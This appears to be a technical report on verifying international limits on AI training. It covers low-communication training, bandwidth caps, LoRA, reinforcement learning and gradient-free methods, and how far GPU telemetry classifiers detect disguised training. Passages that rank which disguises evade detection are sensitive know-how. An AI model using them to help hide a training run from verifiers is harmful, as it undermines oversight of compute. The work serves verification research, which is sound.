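Waiting longer between exchanges makes the model worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies drift further apart, so their average becomes a poorer guide to the update that ordinary training would have made. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this on a small language model, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested a version in which the copies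 don't wait for one another. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a much larger model over the internet:

| Model | Exchange | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, two machines | Every 128 steps | Perplexity 35.35 | 34.13 with ordinary training |
| Same model | Every 128 steps, with 14 times less data | Perplexity 35.48 | 34.13 |
| Same model | Every 512 steps | Perplexity 36.37 | 34.13 |
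| Dense, 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | About 100 times less bandwidth | 69.8 on text tests | 70.1 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active, 170 billion tokens | Same method | 67.9 on text tests | 68.4 |
| Dense, 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold | 67.1% on MMLU | 65.6% for Llama 2 70B |

The smallest gaps may be noise, since exchanging every 128 steps gave a better perplexity than ordinary training (33.33 against 34.12) with four machines instead of two. The last row isn't a controlled comparison, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%).

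Covenant-72B is still the most useful case for a verifier, because it has the same number of layers and the same width as the 70B example. Up to 20 copies of the model contributed at a time, each on at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. For every block of 4,096 weight changes, a copy sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and carried most of the rest over to the next exchange. That works out to an upload of about 2 GB per copy per exchange, which is a 146-fold compression relative to four-byte numbers, or 73-fold relative to BF16.

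Lidin and colleagues report that the chips computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds on the exchange, which means they computed 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model over the internet, the figure was 82%, even though the chips exchanged data only every 100 steps. Low-communication training therefore wastes much less chip time than it used to, but how much it reduces model quality at 72 billion parameters remains uncertain without a matching run that used ordinary training.

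Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B in March 2026 as the largest collaborative run of its kind. It took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 8% of what the 70B example would need for 15 trillion tokens. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026. Other groups report larger models, though parameter counts don't show how much training those models received. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a method for training more than 100 billion parameters over slow connections, and 0G, a company that promotes it, cites a 107-billion-parameter demonstration. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces distributed pretraining at a similar scale.

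*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes runs spread over several clusters from runs that rely on contributions from a community. Covenant-72B is the second kind, since anyone with suitable chips could join. A government hiding a run would probably choose the first kind because it could use faster links and more reliable hardware.

### Where a monitor could sit

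Counters on a chip's network links can record how many bytes it sends and receives. Most of those bytes would come from tensor parallelism, so the verifier would need separate counts for links inside and outside the tensor-parallel group. The operator also controls the chip and might be able to falsify the counts. Network switches can record the volume, direction and timing of traffic between servers, even if the operator encrypts it, but the verifier would have to supply or inspect the switches.

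A verifier could take its own measurements by tapping the cables between groups of chips. Baker and colleagues propose devices, vetted by both sides, that would intercept the data exchanged between chips and compare it with the declared work. They expect some versions could fit existing hardware, while the strongest would require redesigned equipment next to the chip. Their list of open research problems includes checking from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared workload.

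Data volume alone would be a weak test for such a tap. With Covenant-72B's compression and 30 local steps, a group of 128 H200s training the 70B example would upload about 1.9 GB every four minutes, or 7.7 MB/s. A service that sent the cache for only 24 tokens per second would upload as much. The tap would therefore have to check whether the data was cache, for example by recomputing a sample from the prompts.

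### Limiting the bandwidth

A verifier could make the connection between groups of chips too slow for training, which would avoid the need to classify traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on bandwidth or latency in five of the eight proposals they compared. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and only 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction to the outside. Inspectors and cameras would check the cables and switches without seeing any code. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, could prevent hidden wireless links. Scher and Thiergart consider the approach highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years to develop.

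They chose the limit with low-communication training in mind. They assumed that exchanging gradients 100 times less often and compressing them 100-fold would reduce the bandwidth needed to train Llama 3.1 405B from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. A limit of 125 KB/s would then make the run about 100 times slower. They call this adjustment rough and say it is a large source of error.

The margin is smaller in the 70B example. With Covenant-72B's settings, uploading 1.9 GB at 125 KB/s takes 4.3 hours and computation takes four minutes, so training would run about 60 times slower. But the same limit would allow only a sixth of the text that a busy prefill service needs at 17 bits per token. Raising the limit to 0.77 MB/s would give the service the bandwidth it needs and reduce the training slowdown to about tenfold. More local steps would reduce the slowdown further, but the early evidence that Scher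 and Thiergart cite for 500 local steps comes from a 150-million-parameter model, and a 1.1-billion-parameter model already did worse with that many. Compressing the text would help the verifier, because the limit could stay low. Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit per token is likely to be possible.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relays a warning that networking restrictions are becoming "increasingly questionable", because large runs can work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A hundredfold reduction alone would not defeat this limit, since the 70B example would still need 340 MB/s. Combining infrequent exchanges with heavy compression is a greater threat to the limit.

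Splitting one model's layers between groups would not avoid the limit. Each group would have to send 8,192 two-byte activations for every token, and 125 KB/s is enough for fewer than eight tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, training on 15 trillion tokens would take over 600 years.

The limit is easier to enforce inside a declared, monitored data centre, where the verifier can inspect every cable, than outside one. Rahman estimates that training over 100 Mb/s internet connections would cost about three times as much as centralised training, and doubts that governments could cap internet bandwidth effectively.

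Honest operators would have to reorganise their services. Sending the cache for a single token between groups would take 2.6 seconds, so prefill and decode would have to run in the same group. DeepSeek's 2024 design for serving DeepSeek-V3 used at least 320 chips for decode alone, more than the proposed group size. Services that produce images or video might not fit within the limit at all.

Loading a new model would also take too long, about 13 days for the 70B example and 75 days for Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Copies could also exchange weights during that window, although they would have taken about 20,000 local steps since the last exchange, far more than anyone has shown to work. Loading a model requires only incoming data, so the verifier could prevent this exchange by keeping the limit on outgoing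 data.

Limits on communication between groups do not restrict training inside one group. The 70B run would take almost four years on 128 H200s, but about five months on 128 GB300s at the speed NVIDIA measured in NVFP4. The verifier would therefore have to define groups by computing power instead of chip count. About 14 GB300s would match the training speed of 128 H200s, and their combined HBM of roughly 4 TB could still serve DeepSeek-V4-Pro at one byte per weight.

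## Kinds of training that leave fewer signatures

The calculations for the 70B example assume that the operator computes a gradient for every weight and updates the whole model. LoRA, reinforcement learning and gradient-free methods each depart from that assumption. Developers use them for ordinary reasons, such as saving memory or improving a model's reasoning, but these methods also give a verifier less to detect.

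### LoRA

LoRA leaves each table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

table in use = W + scaling factor × BA

The rank is the length of the side that B and A share. At rank 1, a column (1, 2) times a row (3, 4) gives a table with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). One row is always a multiple of the other, so the adapter can't change the two independently. Each extra rank adds another product of a column and a row. For a feed-forward table in the 70B example, a rank-16 adapter has about 590,000 weights, while the table itself has 235 million. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

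The backward pass must still carry the input gradient through every frozen table, because the gradients for adapters in lower layers depend on it. It skips the large weight gradient and computes small ones for A and B instead. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts 2d² + 6dR multiplications for a square table of width d and an adapter of rank R, compared with 3d² for full fine-tuning. For the 70B example at rank 16, that is about 281 billion FLOP per token rather than 420 billion. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that the adapters add arithmetic of their own, but in this example that arithmetic is less than 0.5% of the total.

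Optimizer state shrinks far more, because the rank-16 adapter has only 207 million weights. Its full Adam state takes 3.3 GB instead of 1,130 GB. That is about 1% of the memory of two H200s, so a memory proof with 95% coverage would leave room for it. Copies of the model would exchange 0.8 GB per step instead of 282 GB. The optimizer update, which is the clearest sign of training in Gargiulo's recordings, moves about 6 GB instead of 2.1 TB. The approved weights never change, so a hash of them would not reveal the training.

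This kind of training still stores activations and runs a backward pass through the layers. The gradient for A depends on the layer's input, just as the full weight gradient does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports that prefix tuning, another method that trains a small set of added numbers, needed about 6 times as much memory as inference, while full fine-tuning needed 12 times as much.

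### What LoRA can learn

Thinking Machines fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using LoRA with ranks from 1 to 512, and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and step-by-step reasoning. It performed worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, when batches were large, or when the adapters covered only the attention layers.

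Other comparisons are less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a study of Llama 2 7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning in both instruction tuning and continued pretraining. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. The same summary reports a gap of 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points when both methods used the same training procedure, with 10 to 20 runs each. The choice of learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, since Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning.

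Raising the rank may also add less capacity than expected. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) found that standard LoRA updates have an effective rank far below the configured one. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so models with similar test scores aren't necessarily equivalent.

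A rough capacity estimate shows why LoRA suits fine-tuning better than pretraining. Thinking Machines cites evidence that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and puts the information in text at around 1 bit per token. By those figures, the rank-16 adapter could memorise about 400 million tokens. A 15-trillion-token run has over 36,000 times as many. Useful learning takes less capacity than memorising, so 400 million tokens isn't a strict limit, but Thinking Machines describes wide agreement that LoRA underperforms in settings that resemble pretraining.

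ReLoRA, a method from 2023, is designed to avoid the limit by repeatedly merging the adapter into the main weights and starting a new one. The original tests used models of at most 1.3 billion parameters and began with a period of ordinary full training. Each merge also rewrites the main weights, which restores a signature that LoRA otherwise removes.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

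*RollPacker* (2025) divides each step of reinforcement learning into three stages: generating several answers to each prompt, scoring them, and updating the weights. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version, compares each score with the average for that prompt. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25, so the update makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely.

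Generating the answers is real inference, and it takes most of the time. The measured shares vary with the model and the length of the answers:

- *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation took at least 50% of the time for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.
- In *EfficientRollout* (2026), the share for a 7-billion-parameter model ranged from 58% to 71%, with an average of 64%.
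- *SortedRL* (2026) puts it at up to 70% of computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens.
- The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, the highest for long answers.

Better software can lower the share of time spent on generation. *SPEC-RL* (2025) reuses parts of earlier answers, which cut generation time for one 8-billion-parameter model from 768 to 306 seconds per step. Adding chips for generation also lowers it. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), 64 H200s generated answers in parallel for a 14-billion-parameter model, and each update took 104 to 115 seconds regardless of how many answers the method generated.

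These are mostly shares of time, and the shares of arithmetic are quite different. Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so if the operator trains on every token it generates, the update accounts for at least three quarters of the arithmetic. Generation still takes longer because memory bandwidth limits it, as in any chatbot service. A verifier inspecting the generating chips would therefore see ordinary decode, while the chips performing the updates would show all the signatures of full training.

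Generation takes 70–90% of the run's chip time, so an operator that moved only the updates to a secret site would have to hide the remaining 10–30%.

One sign of training on the generating chips is that their load falls during each step as answers finish. In *EfficientRollout*'s measurements of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, half the answers in a step finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took 123. A chatbot service admits new users as others leave, so its load doesn't usually fall this way. Training doesn't depend on this pattern, though, and developers already try to fill the idle time.

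### New weights for the generating chips

Repeated delivery of new weights is a stronger signature. Training changes the weights at every update, and *RollPacker* explains that generating answers with the latest weights makes training more stable. An ordinary service, by contrast, might keep the same weights for weeks.

Reinforcement learning can produce many versions of a model's weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained this way, went through 10,400 updates, according to Thinking Machines. If the 70B example were updated as many times, each copy that generates answers would receive 1.5 petabytes of weights. According to *SortedRL*, generating the answers for one training step of a 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. If the 70B example received new weights every 20 minutes, each copy would need an average of 118 MB/s, over 900 times the limit of 125 KB/s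 that Scher and Thiergart propose between groups of chips. A verifier who compared the weights in memory with the declared model would also find a mismatch after every update.

LoRA removes most of this traffic. Thinking Machines found that even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It attributes this to how little information the training provides, since the score for a whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens, carries only about one bit. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which provides about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million weights to store them. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results, but did not test this.

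A rank-1 adapter for the 70B example would take 26 MB, so sending one every 20 minutes would need only 22 KB/s, which the bandwidth limit would allow. The approved weights would stay the same, so a verifier would have to notice that the server kept loading new adapters that matched no declared file.

Reinforcement learning can't replace pretraining, because it only works if the model already gives some good answers. If every answer scores zero, the model has nothing to learn from. Thinking Machines estimates that a model also learns about a thousand times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from training on existing text.

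### Training with forward passes only

Gradient-free methods have no backward pass. They make small random changes to the weights, measure the effect on the loss, and update the weights accordingly. Researchers call this zeroth-order optimization because it uses the loss and not its derivatives.

For example, in the network with a single weight of 3, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 5, raising the weight to 3.1 gives a loss of 1.44, and lowering it to 2.9 gives a loss of 0.64. Dividing the difference in loss, 0.8, by the difference in weight, 0.2, gives a gradient of 4, the same as the backward pass gave.

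With more weights, the program changes all of them at once in a random direction. Malladi and colleagues' method, MeZO, repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random seed and use it to generate a small change for every weight.
2. Add the changes and compute the loss on a batch of text.
3. Subtract twice the changes and compute the loss again.
4. Restore the original weights.
5. Move every weight along the same random direction, by an amount that depends on the difference between the losses.

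MeZO regenerates its random changes from the seed each time, so it never has to store them. It also needs no saved activations or gradients and almost no optimizer state. On one 80 GB A100, Malladi and colleagues could fine-tune a model with 30 billion parameters using MeZO, but only 2.7 billion using Adam.

However, MeZO strengthens one signature of training, which is writes to the weights. Its basic form rewrites all the weights four times per step, or 564 GB of writes for the 70B example. Applying MeZO to a LoRA adapter avoids this because only the adapter changes.

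MeZO also needs many more steps. Malladi and colleagues used 20,000 steps for a 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning. MeZO came within 1% of full fine-tuning or beat it on 7 of 11 tasks, but on one test of whether a statement follows from a text, it scored at most 69.6, compared with 83.9 for full fine-tuning. Each step was faster, and training a 30-billion-parameter model took half as many GPU-hours, though Malladi and colleagues attribute this advantage to their particular software.

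Anyone with the original model can rebuild the final model of a MeZO run from the random seed and one number per step. For 20,000 steps, this record takes less than 0.1 MB, so a limit on outgoing data would not keep the trained model inside the data centre.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies try a whole population of random changes before each update. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the usual rule:

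new weights = old weights + learning rate × average of (score × random change)

The scores are relative to the rest of the population, so the weights move towards changes that helped and away from changes that hurt. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models in 2025 with a population of only 30, although researchers had long assumed that large models would need thousands. The chips have to share just one score per member, because each chip can regenerate the other members' random changes from their seeds. For a population of 30, that is 120 bytes at four bytes per score.

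*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) made large populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. In ordinary evolution strategies, every member of the population has its own full set of weights, which the chip must read separately. EGGROLL instead builds each random change to the weights from two thin tables, as LoRA does. For a feed-forward table in the 70B example, a rank-1 change takes 36,864 numbers instead of 235 million. The chip multiplies the whole batch by the shared weights once, then adds a small correction for each member. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed of plain batch inference.

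The resulting workload closely resembles serving many customers' LoRA adapters at once, a comparison Sarkar and colleagues also make. The weight update still looks like training because it is a matrix product that sums over the population and produces a result with the same shape as the weights, much like the weight gradient. But this product is computed only once per update, so it takes less than a thousandth of the arithmetic if each member of the population processes thousands of tokens.

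EGGROLL is a realistic choice for fine-tuning. Sarkar and colleagues used it on a 14-billion-parameter model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs, which raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. GRPO could not train this model in their setup because Adam's state took too much memory. The model was RWKV-7, which has no growing key-value cache and so leaves more memory for a population, but they also report results similar to GRPO's with Qwen transformers. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, halved the number of trials per random change. They tested their version in 14 fine-tuning settings with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and it did better in 11 and was never significantly worse.

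### Noise and the number of parameters

The main objection to gradient-free training is that its gradient estimates get noisier as models grow. Suppose the true gradient for two weights is (4, 2). The random direction (1, 1) gives an estimate of (6, 6), and (1, −1) gives (2, −2), which moves the second weight the wrong way. The two estimates average to the true gradient, but a model with 70 billion weights has 70 billion directions to cover. Malladi and colleagues calculated that estimating from a single random direction could force the operator to cut the learning rate by a factor equal to the number of weights.

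Yet fine-tuning works with far fewer trials than this suggests. Malladi and colleagues propose that a pretrained model's loss curves sharply in only a few directions, and that the slowdown depends on the number of those directions rather than the number of parameters. Other researchers had already fine-tuned language models by adjusting fewer than 200 numbers. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also supports this explanation, because its larger models did not need larger populations, as they should have if parameter count alone set the noise. On school mathematics problems, a model with 0.5 billion parameters needed a population of at least 32 to improve steadily, but models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did nearly as well with 16 as with 64.

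Pretraining from random weights lacks this advantage. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, tried a MeZO-style method on a 355-million-parameter model. Its loss stalled near 8.5, while AdamW's fell below 3.0 in the same number of steps. A loss of 8.5 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a loss of 3.0.

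Larger populations do better but need much more compute. Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small recurrent model, six layers deep and 256 numbers wide, with a population of about a million. The model beat a transformer of the same depth and width trained by plain stochastic gradient descent (3.40 against 3.58 bits per byte, where lower is better), but took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. If the 70B example needed the same increase, 512 H200s would take 177 years instead of 360 days.

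The penalty would probably grow with model size. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, calculate that keeping the error constant makes the compute per step rise with the square of the parameter count. They reduced the noise by splitting a model into experts that train separately, so the experts no longer learn jointly. Their main comparison used models with only 8.4 million parameters. They also cite an earlier run that pretrained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), the largest gradient-free pretraining run in these studies that didn't stall. The 70B example has about 570 times as many parameters.

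Forward-only chips can still assist ordinary pretraining. Ma and colleagues kept the backward pass on one training server and used forward passes on helper chips to estimate how sharply the loss curves along each weight. A 770-million-parameter model reached AdamW's target loss in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5. They emulated the helper chips on the same eight-GPU server, so the result is weak evidence about real data centres. For the 70B example, each refresh of the estimates would send 141 GB of weights out and a gradient-sized list back. A verifier could detect this traffic between groups of chips.

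### Which stages of training the signatures cover

The next table applies these methods to the 70B example. The reinforcement learning column covers only the generating chips, and the evolution strategies column assumes EGGROLL without an added optimizer.

| Signature | Full training | LoRA, rank 16 | Reinforcement learning, generation | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 420 billion | 281 billion | 140 billion | About 140 billion per trial |
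| Weights, gradients and optimizer state | 1,130 GB | 141 GB frozen, plus 3.3 GB | 141 GB | 141 GB |
| Activations kept for a backward pass | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weights that change | All | The adapter only | All, delivered from other chips | All |
| Data sent or received per copy at each update | 282 GB each way | 0.8 GB each way | 141 GB in | One score per member |

The signatures work well for detecting frontier pretraining, because nobody has shown that any of the other methods can replace it at that scale. They also work for full fine-tuning, but LoRA weakens most of them, and gradient-free methods have no backward pass to detect.

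If an agreement restricts only pretraining, the verifier must also judge the size of a job, because full fine-tuning leaves the same signatures. Size is usually enough to tell the two apart. At 40% of peak speed, the 128 H200s that would need almost four years to pretrain the 70B example could fine-tune it on 400 million tokens in 55 minutes. The approach in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* also suits such an agreement, since it looks for large synchronous runs. But the agreement would still let operators improve their existing models by reinforcement learning.

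Physical signatures would be much harder to use for enforcing an agreement that restricts fine-tuning. Training a rank-16 adapter for the 70B example on 400 million tokens would take two H200s about 39 hours. To rule out a job that small, the verifier would have to confirm that the declared service really used nearly all of the chips' time and memory.

If an agreement set a compute threshold of the kind that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* discusses, but counted only chips that run a backward pass, it would leave out every chip in an evolution-strategies run. It would also leave out the chips that handle generation in reinforcement learning, even though generation can take most of the time. A definition based on whether the computation helps change a model's weights would include both, but a verifier could not apply it from the forward passes alone.

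## What counters on the chip can record

AI chips already contain counters that record things like power, memory use and how busy the arithmetic units are. Manufacturers added them so that operators could find overheated or idle hardware. They are simpler than the special instruments a verifier would need to see the shapes of a chip's matrix products or the order in which it reads its weights.

### NVML, DCGM and kernel profilers

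The simplest readings from an NVIDIA chip come through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) and cover the whole chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses nine of them: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is occupied, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over the PCIe link. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these readings, and taking them once a second doesn't measurably slow the work.

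NVML's utilization figure can overstate how much of the chip is in use. It measures the share of time in which at least one program was running, so a program that ran continuously on a small part of the chip would score 100%.

The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is NVIDIA's monitoring software for large installations. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, it can report the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix units, called tensor cores, were active, and the same share for memory. It also measures traffic over PCIe and over NVLink, the fast connection between chips. DCGM takes readings once a second by default and ten times a second at most. NVIDIA describes the overhead as low but gives no figure.

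DCGM's memory figure combines reads and writes, so it can't show the read-write ratio that distinguishes decode from training. Its tensor core figure combines number formats. DCGM does report FP16, FP32 and FP64 arithmetic separately, but only for work outside the tensor cores, which do most of a language model's arithmetic.

Kernel profilers give the most detail. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix product, and a single training step can run thousands of them. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, which programmers use to find out why their code is slow, can count the bytes each kernel reads and writes and the operations it performs in each number format.

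| Signature | Nine NVML readings | DCGM activity counters | Kernel profiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of matrix arithmetic | Only whether the chip is busy | Share of cycles with tensor cores active | Operations in each kernel |
| Number format | No | Only outside the tensor cores | Yes |
| Shapes of matrix products | No | No | Partly, by inference |
| Memory occupied | Yes | No | No |
| Memory traffic | Share of time in use | Share of cycles, reads and writes combined | Bytes read and written, separately |
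| Order of memory addresses | No | No | No |
| Changes to the weights | No | No | No |
| Traffic leaving the chip | PCIe | PCIe and NVLink | Not its purpose |
| Power | Yes | No | No |
| Sampling | Once a second in the study | Up to ten times a second | Every kernel |
| Overhead | Too small to measure | Low, no figure given | 1,200–5,300% in one system |

Other manufacturers offer similar readings. *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for the Omnia cluster management toolkit, lists two percentages for AMD's GPUs, one for the compute units and one for the memory controller. The memory figure doesn't separate reads from writes either. Google gives customers comparable figures for its AI chips, called TPUs.

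### Reading DCGM for the 70B example

Two of DCGM's readings together give a rough estimate of arithmetic intensity. When an H200 trains the 70B example at 40% of peak speed, its tensor cores should be active in about 40% of cycles and its memory in about 4%:

(0.40 × 989 TFLOP/s) / (0.04 × 4.8 TB/s) ≈ 2,100 FLOP per byte

In decode with 64 users, the memory would be active in up to 80% of cycles, which NVIDIA gives as the practical maximum, and the tensor cores in about 13%. That works out to 33 FLOP per byte. A verifier could therefore use DCGM to check that a chip declared as decode-only is running decode. Prefill, however, would give almost the same readings as training.

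Estimating the amount of arithmetic from active cycles introduces some error. In NVIDIA's demonstration on an A100, the tensor cores were active 93% of the time but delivered 253 TFLOP/s, 81% of the chip's rated speed. Not knowing the number format can cause a much larger error, up to about sixfold on a GB300.

Averaging also hides short events. When 512 H200s train the 70B example, the Adam update takes each chip 0.86 milliseconds. The update would raise a reading averaged over 100 milliseconds by less than one percentage point, and a one-second reading by less than a tenth of a point. A tensor core reading of 20% could likewise come from steady light work or from cores that ran at full speed for a fifth of the interval.

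The record may also have gaps. According to NVIDIA, software can't read some groups of counters at the same time on GPUs of the A100's generation and older. DCGM alternates between these groups instead, but at high sampling rates some readings come back as zero. DCGM also has to pause while a developer uses a profiler, and its activity readings stay blank until it resumes. Honest developers would cause such gaps too, so a verifier would need a rule for how many to allow.

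### A classifier built on nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well the NVML readings alone can identify training. They ran 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, totaling 1,404 runs. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The training runs included image classifiers and language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and 421 of them were disguised in some way.

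The researchers divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power and how much it varied. They then classified each window using a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree puts the statistics through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the trees vote on the classification.

Across all nine GPU models, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 chips running only permitted work would have about 31 chips flagged at any moment. If the errors were random, averaging over an hour would remove most of them. But if one customer's service resembled training, the classifier might flag it all day.

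When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on runs from all but one GPU model and tested it on the one left out, accuracy stayed above 99%. A classifier trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data centre chips, so a verifier would need examples from a wide range of hardware.

### Accuracy against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari then played both sides for five rounds, designing new disguises and retraining the classifier on them. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had seen examples of a family, it detected that family every time. The harder test was to leave one family out of the training data and see whether the classifier still caught it:

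| Type of disguise | Families | Detected with no disguises in the training data | Detected after training on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip looks | 6 | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use | 1 | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating other workloads | 2 | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Presenting training as inference | 3 | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combinations | 2 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading work over several chips | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
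| Full-model training, built with knowledge of the classifier | 1 | Not tested | 87% |
| LoRA, diluted and built with knowledge of the classifier | 1 | Not tested | 43% |

The average was 95.2% for the 18 families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% for all 20. These averages weight each family equally, but an operator would choose whichever disguise worked best, so the lowest figures are the relevant ones. The lowest was 59.1% among families designed without inside knowledge, and 42.6% among those designed with it, for diluted LoRA. Both are much better than the classifier's results before it had seen any disguises, when it missed one family entirely.

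The result for several chips is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute it partly to the classifier detecting the exchange of gradients and weights over NVLink, but none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic. The classifier can only have detected indirect effects, such as changes in power while chips waited for one another. The tests used at most eight chips in one server, and communication between servers may affect the readings differently.

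### Which signatures the classifier uses

For deployment, Rahman and Tajdari recommend a two-stage version. The first stage uses all the statistics to separate machine learning from other work. The second separates training from inference, and it omits every statistic that gives an absolute level of power, memory or clock speed, leaving only those that describe the shape and rhythm of the readings over time. This keeps the classifier from learning the levels typical of particular chips or models and stops an operator from escaping detection by matching the levels of inference.

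The change is hard to reconcile with their argument that the only thing an operator can't hide is that training uses three times as much energy per token as inference. The energy a chip uses in a 30-second window is its average power multiplied by 30 seconds, so a classifier that ignores the level of power also ignores energy, and the second stage must rely on timing.

One reading per second is too slow to properly record a cycle shorter than two seconds, and a training step for the 70B example on 512 H200s takes about two seconds. The smaller models in the study probably had much shorter steps, so the classifier must have relied on slower patterns or on irregular variation. One of its statistics is meant to detect epochs, or repeated passes through the training data. A frontier pretraining run uses most of its text only once or a few times, so this pattern may be missing or take weeks to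 repeat.

The runs were also short. All 1,404 took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each, so startup took a noticeable share of the time. Some of the statistics describe how memory use grows in the first 30 seconds, a phase that a months-long run goes through only when it starts or restarts.

The full classifier probably relied heavily on absolute levels and short-term variation. It was still right 98.15% of the time with five-second windows, which hold only about five readings, too few to reveal a slow rhythm. The 98.2% figure comes from the version with all 166 statistics, so it may overstate how well the second stage performs without the levels.

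On this evidence, the classifier depends heavily on incidental signatures, such as the way common software loads data and starts a job. These signatures survived most of the disguises, which makes them useful against a customer running ordinary software. Rahman and Tajdari did not test disguises that use custom kernels, which a well-funded operator could write. They also did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, a serious gap because such services make up much of the permitted work in a real data centre.

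### Counting inside individual kernels

More detailed counters could get closer to the necessary signatures. Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used Nsight Compute in *Wave* to check the size of a model during inference. According to their code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, a customer could use this method to confirm that a cloud company is running a model at least as large as the one it sells, and a regulator could use it to check that a model stays below a permitted size.

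The method relies on the number of bytes each kernel loads. To generate one token with the 70B example, a feed-forward kernel has to read a table of 8,192 by 28,672 weights, or 470 MB in BF16. A count of 470 MB therefore limits how large or small the table can be. The software collects these counts and searches for a model shape that fits both them and the operator's claim. The repository has tests on two consumer GPUs and an H100, including cases where an operator splits large matrix products into smaller ones to make the model look smaller.

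Rahman and Tajdari give *Wave*'s accuracy as 87–93%. This isn't comparable with their own 98.2%, because *Wave* distinguishes kinds of inference and wasn't designed to detect training. Kernel counts could plausibly detect training too. The weight gradient is the same size however many tokens go into it, which might be visible in the number of bytes each kernel writes.

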